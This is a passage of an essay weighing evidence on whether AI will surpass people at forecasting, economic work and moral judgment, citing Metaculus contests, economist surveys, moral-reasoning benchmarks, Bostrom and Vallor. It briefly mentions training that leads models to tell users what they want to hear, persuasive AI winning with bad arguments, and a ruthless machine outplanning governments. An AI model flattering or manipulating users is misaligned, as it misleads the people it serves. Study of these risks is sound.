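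Alexander sees no reason why the limit on forecasting should lie at the human level. He says people would have put it at professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters without software in 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never thought human ability was fixed, and that better polls and training can improve it. They claim that huge amounts of computation don't give a machine the decisive advantage in forecasting that they do in chess.

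Several contests have tested AI forecasters against people. From January to April 2026, Metaculus, the forecasting website, ran one with 173 AI bots. Ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on the other questions and combined their forecasts, then did the same for the ten Pros. For a yes-or-no question, the score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

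score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did.

| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability relative to Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9% lower |
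| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1% lower |

The bots nearly caught up within a year. In November, Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people in the Metaculus Cup and on ForecastBench, a benchmark that uses only events that haven't happened yet, so AI can't have read the answers. The best systems are mostly specialised and come from start-ups, and he puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. Earlier in 2026, *AI is Not Normal Technology* had cited a projection that AI would reach parity on ForecastBench in mid-2027.

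The spring comparison had only ninety-nine questions, too few to show which team was better, and nine of the ten Pros each beat every individual bot. Many of Metaculus's questions were not about politics but about things like car deliveries, petrol prices and global temperatures, and every question resolved within a few months. A bot that follows the news closely can do well on such questions without being able to predict how a trade war will affect an alliance over ten years.

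Even conclusive evidence that bots forecast as well as trained people would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI wouldn't *outperform* trained people by much. If people are already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, bots should catch up and then stop improving, but if people are far from it, bots should overtake them and keep improving. Both scenarios fit the results so far, but they imply different results for 2027.

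Metaculus found a hint that the bots had room to improve. It ran eight pairs of bots that used the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and the bot that reasoned more won in every pair. If extra reasoning made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, although the tests weren't fully independent because the bots answered the same questions. So more computation helps with forecasting, at least for bots below the level of the best people, but it may stop helping as bots get closer to that level.

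The prediction also needs a clearer description of the human team. Narayanan and Kapoor originally allowed it "simple automated tools", but they also say that human ability includes people's mastery of AI. If the team may consult the best AI forecaster, it can copy the answer and so can hardly lose by much. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that this makes the claim true by construction. It points out that Garry Kasparov was still promoting teams of people and chess computers in 2017, although the people had stopped adding anything around 2013. A fair test would allow spreadsheets and polling averages but no language model.

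She also disputes their prediction that AI won't outperform people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In a study she cites, GPT-4 was usually more persuasive in debates than human opponents when it had personal information about the person it was debating. But changing someone's opinion in a debate is much easier than getting them to harm themselves or their finances.

Cheap AI forecasts would be valuable even if they were only as accurate as those of human superforecasters. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A town council could not afford such a team for a decision about a bus route, but it could afford an AI.

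But the council needs to know what would happen *if* it changed the route. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions like this about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI probably still trails the best superforecasters on these questions.

Causal questions are even harder. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that the economy will do badly if the opposition wins an election. Voters may have turned to the opposition because the economy was already failing, so the forecast doesn't show that the opposition's policies would cause harm. Nobody can rerun an election to find out. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

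### Is there a limit on prediction itself?

The Fragile Families Challenge gives the clearest evidence that more data and better methods don't always produce good predictions about people. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who published the results in 2020, gave 160 teams of researchers data on about 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

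The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship, and only about a twentieth in the other outcomes. Their typical error was about 11% smaller than that of guessing the average for everyone in the first two cases, and less than 3% smaller in the rest. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the most sophisticated ones.

The teams used the machine learning of the late 2010s, and today's AI might do better. But 160 teams using different methods all did badly, most likely because the data didn't contain the information they needed. The data wouldn't show, for example, that a teacher was about to take an interest in a child, or that a parent's employer was about to close. An AI that could talk to each family every week might predict much more, but many families would refuse the loss of privacy. The challenge is therefore strong evidence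 of a limit on what can be predicted from a given set of data, but weaker evidence of a limit on what could be predicted from any data.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks AI is unlikely to predict outcomes in complex systems whose parts influence one another, according to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning. People also react to predictions, so if an AI announced that a bank would fail in March, the bank's customers would withdraw their money before then.

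But many social policies don't require predictions about individuals. An insurer can't say which houses will burn down but can set premiums from the number that usually do. A city that knows roughly how many families will face eviction can fund enough legal aid for all of them. Predictions about individual families matter most when the city wants to help a family before it knows they are in trouble, and the challenge's results suggest that greater intelligence would help least with those predictions.

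### What do economists expect?

If slow diffusion were the only thing holding AI back, economists might expect a boom once AI had spread. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about what they expect. The survey appeared in March 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results.

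In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, writes prize-worthy books and shortens years of research to months or days. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people. The respondents knew that the scenario described what AI could do, not how widely people used it.

If that happens, economists expect the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year. They expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. When forecasters assumed no particular scenario, the median forecast in every group was 2.5% growth, compared with about 2% in official and private forecasts. Over 20 years, growth of 2.5% makes an economy 64% larger, and growth of 3.5% makes it 99% larger. The difference is big, but the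 United States grew at about the faster rate after the Second World War.

Economists gave several reasons for caution, including slow adoption, an ageing population, possible shortages of infrastructure, political responses and the history of earlier technologies. Another is the Baumol effect, in which the parts of an economy that don't become more productive hold back the rest. Suppose AI does half of all work for free and can't do the other half. All workers can then move to the half it can't do, but if people want the two kinds of output in fixed proportions, total output can at most double. Doubling over 20 years means growth of 3.5% a year.

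By the same calculation, the economists' forecast looks low for their own scenario. If AI did 90% of the work, output could rise tenfold, or by about 12% a year for 20 years. AI that surpasses people at *most* cognitive and physical tasks should be able to do well over half the work. Economists who expect only 3.5% growth must therefore think that much of this ability will go unused for a long time, or that the remaining work will be very hard to expand. Both are possible, but the history of electricity isn't enough evidence for either when the new technology also does research.

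AI company leaders expect more disruption. Dario Amodei has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. But the median AI company employee in the survey also forecast growth of 2.5%, so economists differ mainly with a few chief executives rather than with AI companies as a whole. Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within each group than between groups.

They also found that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Even if everyone agreed on the date of superintelligence, most of the disagreement about its economic effects would remain.

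Radiology shows how hard it is to predict AI's effects from its abilities alone. In his failed forecast, Geoffrey Hinton assumed that radiologists' jobs would disappear once AI read scans better than they did. Narayanan points out that demand for radiologists is likely to grow for decades, although nobody has identified an ability in which they still beat AI. He suspects that jobs are more than bundles of tasks. Someone has to talk to the surgeon and take responsibility for the report, and cheaper scans may lead doctors to order more of them.

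### Which problems lack a solution?

Greater intelligence should help most with problems where people agree on the goal and mainly lack the knowledge to reach it. Nobody knows how to stop Alzheimer's disease, for example, but almost everyone would recognise a treatment that did. Clinical trials would still take years, but fewer would fail if an AI proposed better drugs.

For other problems, people know much of the solution but haven't carried it out. Narayanan and Kapoor note that American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Alexander himself lists unaffordable housing and antibiotic resistance among the problems that earlier generations let grow. He mentions them to argue for preparing early for AI risks, but they also show that a known remedy achieves little when nobody has both the power and the incentive to apply it.

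AI could still help here by making the remedy cheaper. Governments agreed more easily on clean electricity once solar panels cost less than coal, so engineers solved part of a problem that had looked purely political. But in some problems, one side's gain is another's loss. If AI lets both parties to a lawsuit file ten times as many documents, neither is better off and the court takes longer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such arms races to absorb much of AI's benefit in law and scientific research.

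The hardest social problems are those where people disagree about what would count as a solution. Building more homes lowers rents, which tenants want and many landlords do not. Among economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, 71.8% support retraining for workers affected by AI and only 13.7% support a job guarantee, while the public favours both. Some of that disagreement is about facts, and better conditional forecasts could reduce it. But even with a perfect forecast of how a job guarantee would affect growth and employment, a country would still have to decide how much growth to give up so that everyone who wants a job can have one.

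## Can AI surpass people in moral judgment?

Deciding how much growth to give up for a job guarantee takes moral judgment as well as economics. If AI will exceed people at all cognitive tasks, it should exceed them at the reasoning behind such decisions. But good moral judgment also depends on caring about the right things, and it is often unclear how to tell whether one judgment is better than another.

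### Does "all cognitive tasks" include ethics?

Much of moral judgment is cognitive. Someone deciding whether to report a colleague's fraud has to work out who would suffer, remember what they promised and to whom, and compare the case with similar ones. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it would have to be a better moral philosopher than any person. Bostrom's definition is looser because it requires superintelligence to surpass people only in "virtually all" domains, and ethics could be an exception.

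Almost everybody knows that theft and murder are wrong, so being better at ethics must mean knowing more than that. Müller counts a question as part of AI ethics only if we don't readily know the right thing to do. By that standard, whether killing with AI is permissible in certain circumstances is an ethical problem, but killing with AI is not one in itself. An AI would therefore have to show that it is better than people on the questions where people are least able to check its answers.

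### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

A machine could excel at moral reasoning and still not act morally. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes an influential argument for this, based on the orthogonality thesis. The thesis states that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, which is useful for any goal. A machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay would benefit from better planning just as much as a machine built to cure malaria. He allows minor exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

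The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a machine could believe that lying is wrong and have no desire to avoid it. The thesis could still hold if he was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, because a machine could have stronger competing desires, or could be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

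The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. But developers train language models on human writing and then reward behaviour that people approve of, so the resulting goals may be much closer to ours than a goal like counting grains of sand. The thesis shows only that intelligence alone does not guarantee this.

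### The Kantian view

Immanuel Kant held that morality follows from reason, so a fully rational being would act morally. If intelligence brings this kind of rationality, a machine far more intelligent than people would also be far more moral.

A post on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) gives two reasons to doubt that intelligent machines would converge on the same values. Possible artificial minds differ from each other much more than human minds do, so it would be surprising if machines built to fight wars, prove theorems and comfort lonely people all came to want the same things. Even if rational agents do converge, a machine could be extremely effective at getting what it wants without the kind of reflection that would lead it to those shared values.

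The disagreement is partly about words. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be brilliant at planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. A Kantian can likewise call the sand-counting machine irrational, and Bostrom can accept that without giving up his thesis. His definition is more useful for predicting what machines will do, because a machine that plans well can change the world even if its goals are irrational.

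The two views lead to very different expectations about whether superintelligence will turn out well, but have little bearing on when it will arrive. If the Kantian view is correct, greater intelligence is a reason to expect a good outcome, although developers would have less control because a machine might reject the values they gave it. If Bostrom is correct, the outcome depends on which goals developers manage to instil, and greater intelligence makes a mistake in those goals more dangerous.

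Models that reason more sometimes give different moral answers. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the answers of two OpenAI models, each asked 1,000 times about two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o advised pulling it 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, advised it 99.2% of the time. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man to his death. GPT-4o never advised this, but o1-mini did 40.1% of the time.

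This is poor support for the Kantian view. Kant forbade using a person merely as a means, and pushing the man does that, so the reasoning model moved away from Kant's own ethics. But it isn't strong evidence against the view, because the two models differ in more than how much they reason.

### Four kinds of moral ability

The claim that AI is good at ethics could refer to at least four abilities, which a hospital can illustrate:

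| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Knowing moral arguments | Listing the reasons for and against telling a dying patient the truth |
| Giving advice that people rate highly | Writing an answer that the patient's family finds wise |
| Acting well under pressure | Admitting a mistake that the hospital wants to hide |
| Having the standing to decide for others | Being the relative whom the patient chose to make decisions |

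A person can understand ethics without acting ethically. A professor of ethics, for example, may know the arguments against lying and still lie to keep her job. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a classification of AI abilities, similarly separates judging a situation from standing by that judgment and from acting on it despite fear, risk or opposition.

Standing, or the right to decide, differs from skill because greater skill doesn't confer it. The patient's sister can decide for him because he chose her, even if the professor reasons better. AI could therefore surpass everyone at moral reasoning and still have no right to decide anything unless people gave it that authority.

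### Do people prefer moral advice from AI?

Most early experiments measured how highly people rate AI's moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a student in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers chose the best student answers from a group of 68 but used GPT-4's first attempts.

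The participants picked the better passage in each pair on ten qualities, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. Over the ten pairs, they chose GPT-4's passage as the more intelligent about three more times than the student's. They also agreed with GPT-4 more often and thought its author more virtuous and trustworthy, but found neither author more compassionate. After the researchers revealed that a computer had written half the passages, 80% of participants correctly identified the computer more than half the time. So GPT-4 failed to pass for a person, possibly because its answers seemed too good.

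GPT-4's answers were also about 25% longer, and many participants mentioned length and word choice as clues. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style. The comparison was also with first-year students, who are a low standard for claiming that AI surpasses people.

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o against a much higher standard, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* adds that the raters saw no significant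 difference in nuance.

These raters were members of the public, and GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns in training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) dealt with both problems in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies so that it could copy his style. Their raters included a panel of academics and clergy, as well as 69 business students and 100 people recruited online.

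Some participants scored single pieces of advice for usefulness without knowing the source, and rated Appiah's and GPT-4's about equally. Others saw both and chose the more useful one:

| Raters | Choices in favour of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| People recruited online | 59.6% |
| Academics and clergy | 55.5% |
| Business students | 51.3% |
| All | 57% |

Only the results for the online group and for all participants combined were statistically significant. Eleven experts made these choices, which is too few to show whether experts in general prefer either source. The experiment does show that a model from 2023 could write advice that seemed as useful as a leading philosopher's.

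### Why high ratings don't make advice correct

Readers may prefer advice because it is clear, confident or polite, or because it tells them what they already believe. In a slaveholding town in 1850, many readers would have given high marks to a columnist who advised returning a runaway slave to his owner, so a survey of ratings would have made terrible advice look good.

In Scientific American, Gary Marcus made a related objection to Dillion's study. A person who reads an answer quickly may reject it even though Appiah spent a long time working out good reasons for it. Expert ratings would reduce this problem but not remove it, because experts can share a mistake too.

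Comparing an AI's judgments with average opinion has the same weakness, and it is easy to do badly. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two older ChatGPT models' ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. That can happen because correlation ignores scale. If people rate three acts at −1, 0 and 1 and a model rates them at −3, 0 and 3, the correlation is perfect even though the model is far more extreme. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, though that doesn't mean the models were wrong.

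### Evaluations of moral competence in 2026

Researchers have therefore begun to examine how models reach their moral answers. In *Nature* in February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are acceptable, and it is competent if it gives them because of the morally relevant facts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains the "facsimile problem", which is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

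A hospital that wanted AI to allocate organs couldn't test it on every possible patient. If the model's good answers came from imitating familiar examples, it might answer badly in an unfamiliar case. Haas and colleagues regard competence as probably the best evidence that a model will behave reliably at scale, according to UAB, one co-author's university.

Some philosophers use a stricter standard for moral competence, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current models don't meet this standard. But a model could lack all three and still be better than people at finding and weighing moral reasons, which is enough for a forecast about cognitive tasks.

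The best evidence concerns knowledge of moral arguments. The MoReBench benchmark contains 1,000 dilemmas, each with a marking scheme written by philosophers. Strong models' essays met only about 60–75% of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this scoring unfair, because a good essay develops one line of thought and doesn't try to mention everything. They had models write the marking schemes instead. On 100 dilemmas, the schemes from three leading models covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points. Those from four small models covered 81–86%, although the small models' essays scored far lower than the leading models'. Writing a marking scheme may therefore mostly test familiarity with moral concepts, which even a small model picks up from its training text.

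On a selection of dilemmas, the models also made more than twice as many points that the philosophers missed as the philosophers made that the models missed. About 45% of the models' extra points concerned framing and practical wisdom, such as giving a balanced account of the dilemma. Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers wouldn't count all of these as moral considerations.

Zhu and Lazar then had AI rewrite the 44% of the philosophers' criteria that were too specific by the benchmark's own rules, and the average essay score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. This result is less convincing because GPT-5.4, one of the models whose score rose, proposed the rewrites. Nobody has scored people on the essay task, so we don't know whether a typical philosopher would score above or below 70.9.

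Written dilemmas also make the model's task easier than it would be in life. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object in *Discerning What Matters* that most tests highlight the morally important facts, which someone in a real situation would have to notice. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by adding irrelevant material to the cases. The additions changed how many moral features all eight tested models listed but made little difference to the content of those features. However, Zhu and Lazar cite another study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Both findings could be right, since a model might notice the same considerations each time but weigh them differently.

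In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) directly tested how models weigh moral values against each other. They asked five models which of two examples was worse, using seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness, disloyalty and violations of sanctity. The seven kinds form 21 pairs, or 126 across six levels of severity, and the researchers asked about each pair in both orders.

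A model that weighs these wrongs should have transitive preferences. If it judges harm worse than unfairness and unfairness worse than disloyalty, it should also judge harm worse than disloyalty. Without transitivity, no single ranking can describe its choices. A single ranking fitted 36 of the researchers' 60 sets of 21 choices. Only eight of those 36 also passed a stricter test, which required the model to favour the higher-ranked wrong with at least 90% probability in every choice.

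A score of 36 out of 60 is well above chance, since a model that answered at random would pass only about one set in 400. There are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways to answer a set's 21 two-way questions, and only 7!, or 5,040, of them are consistent with a ranking of the seven items.

The effect of order is more troubling. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the two examples changed the model's ranking or the places where its choices didn't fit one. Some of these changes may be small, since two neighbours in the ranking trading places would count, but others were large. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, then as the second-least serious when the order changed. Order also affects people's moral judgments, and Wasson and colleagues didn't try to establish whether it affects models more.

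When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all the sets, four of the five models seemed to share a sensible hierarchy, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But these average rankings didn't match the rankings from any individual set. Studies that report only averages can therefore make a model's values look far more stable than they are.

Wasson and colleagues' experiment needed the probabilities behind each model's first word, so they switched reasoning off and had to leave out Anthropic's models. A model that reasons before it answers may be more consistent. Passing the test would also prove little by itself, because a model could rank wrongful acts alphabetically and still be perfectly transitive.

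None of these tests shows how a model behaves under pressure, because the models only answered questions. Earlier research that Wasson and colleagues cite found that the values models report don't predict their later judgments, so their answers may be a poor guide to their conduct. AI doesn't need to fear for its job or reputation, which removes some common reasons for behaving badly. But training can introduce other problems, such as a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

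### A dilemma without an answer key

Suppose a hospital has one liver and two patients who will both die without it. Ana is 30 and would gain 30 years of life. Ben is 62 and would gain 12 years, but he has waited longer, and the hospital told its patients that it would go by waiting time. Three doctors agree on all these facts:

- One wants to save as many years of life as possible, and chooses Ana.
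- One thinks that the hospital must keep its word, and chooses Ben.
- One thinks that Ana and Ben have an equal claim to live, and would toss a coin.

Ana would gain 18 more years of life than Ben, so choosing Ben makes sense if keeping the hospital's word matters more than those years. Better medical predictions might change the 18 to 15 or 25, but they can't determine how many years of life a promise is worth.

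A test that marked "Ana" as correct would reward the doctor who shares the test-writer's values. Machine ethics has long had this problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program, MedEthEx, that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, she rated how strongly four duties applied and said what the doctor should do, and the program looked for a rule that fitted her answers. It needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. When the doctors disagree, a language model has no single judgment to match, but Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations still focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgments.

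Moral realists think that moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. A realist could say that the hospital ought to choose Ana, choose Ben, or flip the coin, and that the missing answer key shows only that we don't yet know which. People were wrong about slavery for centuries, and a more intelligent mind might find mistakes we still make. On this view, AI could surpass people in ethics, as it could in any other subject that has correct answers.

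If an AI surpassed people in moral judgment, they would have difficulty recognising it. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, but if an AI concluded that the hospital must toss a coin, the doctors couldn't easily tell whether it had made a discovery or an error. They could check its facts, look for contradictions, and see whether its argument convinced people who had started out disagreeing, but a persuasive AI might convince those people with a bad argument.

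Value pluralists think that saving years of life, keeping promises and treating people equally are separate values with no common scale. A pluralist can also be a realist, who thinks the values are real even though nothing fixes an exchange rate between them. If pluralists are right, more than one choice can be reasonable. AI could still do better than people by ruling out bad answers, such as selling the liver to the highest bidder, or by finding an option that everyone had missed, such as a living donor for Ana. But it couldn't do better than a thoughtful doctor at choosing between the reasonable answers, because none of them would be more correct than the others. This would limit how far AI could surpass people in ethics, much as randomness limits how accurate forecasts can be.

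Given such disagreement, Haas and colleagues argue that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments, not impose one. One way to do this is to choose according to a mixture of consistent rankings. Wasson and colleagues checked whether their models' choices looked like such a mixture, and only 13 of the 60 sets of choices did.

### AI as an aid to moral judgment

AI could also improve people's moral judgment instead of replacing it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call for AI tools that help people reason, negotiate and make decisions, and want them widely used before progress speeds up. They expect an intelligence explosion to raise hard ethical questions in quick succession, including what rights digital beings should have.

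To show why speed matters, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. His brother Robert later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier. An AI adviser that could set out the main considerations within seconds would be valuable, although people would still need time to think about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that AI could distort a society's reasoning instead of improving it.

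The 2026 evaluations support using AI to list moral considerations more than to give verdicts. Models cover most of the points philosophers raise and add others, but their choices between values can depend on which option comes first. Using AI only to list considerations also lets the person who has to live with the decision weigh them.

AI verdicts could also make moral opinion more uniform. In an experiment described in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, bilingual students chose among three responses to a runaway trolley: 26.9% would push a man in front of it, 34% would flip a switch, and 39.2% would do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose to flip the switch. If everyone followed their advice, the disagreement would disappear even though no one had shown that the other two answers were wrong.

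Relying heavily on AI might also weaken people's own judgment. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's point that using AI to act as if one had a special form of intelligence is easier than becoming more intelligent. A manager who consults a chatbot before every difficult conversation may treat her staff better in those conversations but be no better when she has to respond on the spot.

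People are wary of ethical advice from AI at first, but less so once they have read some. Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups and asked whether they preferred ethical advice from a human expert or from AI. Those who hadn't seen any advice preferred the human in 72.6% of cases. The figure was 53.2% among those who had read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled, and 46.3% among those who had read them without labels. People may therefore come to rely on AI once they have tried it. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* notes that displays of emotion and confidence make a chatbot seem more human, which could increase this reliance.

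None of these experiments followed people for long enough to see whether their judgment got worse, so the worry is plausible but untested. Advice can also teach, as a good mentor's does, especially if the AI asks what the user thinks first. The danger is greater with moral advice than with arithmetic, where anyone can check one calculator against another. People who had lost the habit of working through dilemmas would be worse at noticing when an AI's advice was bad, and they would have no agreed answers to check it against.

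## What do critics say the word "surpass" leaves out?

Some critics object to the capability framing, which describes AI and compares it with people only by the tasks it can perform. An AI could give better moral advice than any person without caring about anyone it advised, so these critics think it is wrong to say that AI surpasses people, however well it performs.

### Vallor's argument against "superhuman"

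Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, an essay from 2024, argues that nobody should call AI "superhuman". Vallor is a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh and used to work at Google as an AI ethicist. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People call an AI superhuman if it outperforms humans at many tasks.
2. "Superhuman" means "human, but more so". A superhuman being has the powers that humans have, and either has them to a greater degree or has others as well.
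3. Being human involves much more than performing tasks. People love, suffer, hope and care, and many things they value, such as playing with a child, have no correct output.
4. Today's AI does none of this, so it isn't superhuman, and the label implies that whatever it lacks is unimportant.
5. People who accept the label come to see themselves, and one another, as slow and inefficient machines.

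Vallor illustrates the second step with Superman. He is superhuman because he not only flies but also desires, grieves and doubts more intensely than we do. Flight alone wouldn't be enough, since a rocket flies too, and nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning people.

This step in Vallor's argument is weaker than it looks, because people also use "superhuman" for a single ability. Calling a program superhuman at chess doesn't imply that it is a higher being, just as calling a weightlifter's strength superhuman implies nothing about her kindness. Vallor's argument works better against headlines about "superhuman AI" that don't specify the ability.

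### Bengio's reply

At a machine learning conference in September 2023, Vallor put her objection to Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. She asked how a system without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. By her account, Bengio interrupted to ask, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" He then asked why a silicon machine couldn't perform any computation that a brain performs. Later in the session, he returned to her question and seemed to want common ground.

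Three months earlier, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2023) had defined an AI as superhuman if it "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Bengio argues that scientists agree brains are biological machines, and that nothing suggests people can't build machines at least as intelligent. At the time, he was 95% confident that superhuman AI would arrive in five to 20 years.

Vallor and Bengio were partly answering different questions. Vallor objected to people describing AI as superhuman when the available products lacked basic features of a human mind. Bengio was forecasting systems that did not yet exist, so the shortcomings of chatbots in 2023 aren't evidence against his forecast. If the brain is a machine, another machine might one day do everything it does, possibly including empathy. Vallor accepts that brains may carry out some kind of biological computation, although she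 doubts that this fully explains them. But Bengio's question about the brain doesn't resolve her objection, because it doesn't show that outperforming people at tasks is enough to make something more than human.

Vallor came away thinking that they disagreed about people, not about machines. Her argument combines three charges, and a reader can accept one without the others:

- The conceptual charge is that performing tasks is only part of intelligence.
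- The ethical charge is that comparing people with machines by their output devalues people.
- The practical charge is that the comparison leads researchers and governments to pursue the wrong goals.

### Is intelligence more than performing tasks?

Vallor says that for decades AGI meant a machine equivalent to a human mind. She quotes a definition from IBM that still requires "self-aware consciousness". OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Vallor calls this change a bait-and-switch because the new definition ignores everything that has no market price. Running a nursery would count, for example, but bringing up one's own children might not.

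Vallor is only half right about the history. According to a Nautilus interview with her, Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?" with whether a machine's answers could pass for a person's. I. J. Good's 1965 definition also concerns what a machine can do, not what it experiences. So researchers have defined machine intelligence by performance from the beginning. Counting only performance that someone would pay for is newer, and not everyone does it. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, test cognitive abilities regardless of their economic value.

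Any definition that researchers can test will still favour some abilities over others. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that definitions limited to cognitive tasks exclude physical ones such as walking. They also think that a definition should be measurable, and propose measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That is reasonable for engineers, but it is much easier to measure how fast someone learns a game than how playful or courageous they are.

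People who worry about dangerous AI have a good reason to define capability without reference to values. Bengio calls an AI "superdangerous" if it is superhuman and would seriously threaten humanity if it had the wrong goals. The skills that could make an AI superdangerous include strategy, persuasion, hacking and inventing new technology, and none of them requires kindness. If "superhuman" required compassion, the term would exclude a ruthless machine that could outplan every government, which is exactly what Bengio wants to warn about. His approach relies on the idea behind the orthogonality thesis, that a machine can be highly intelligent whatever its goals are. He adds that an AI could be catastrophic without beating people at everything, since even a virus, which isn't intelligent, could destroy humanity.

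A machine doesn't need feelings to take someone's job either. A company that needs a contract translated pays for the translation whether or not the translator loves languages. Vallor agrees, and told Nautilus that an AI could be "as mindless as a toaster" and still replace a worker.

The exceptions are jobs in which another person's attention is part of the service. A dying patient may want company from someone who also knows what it is to fear death. AI may soon be better than most nurses at saying comforting things, but it can't be a person who will also die and who chose to sit with the patient. A forecast that AI will surpass people at "virtually all cognitive tasks" can therefore be true or false of the same job, depending on which of these the forecaster counts as the nurse's task.

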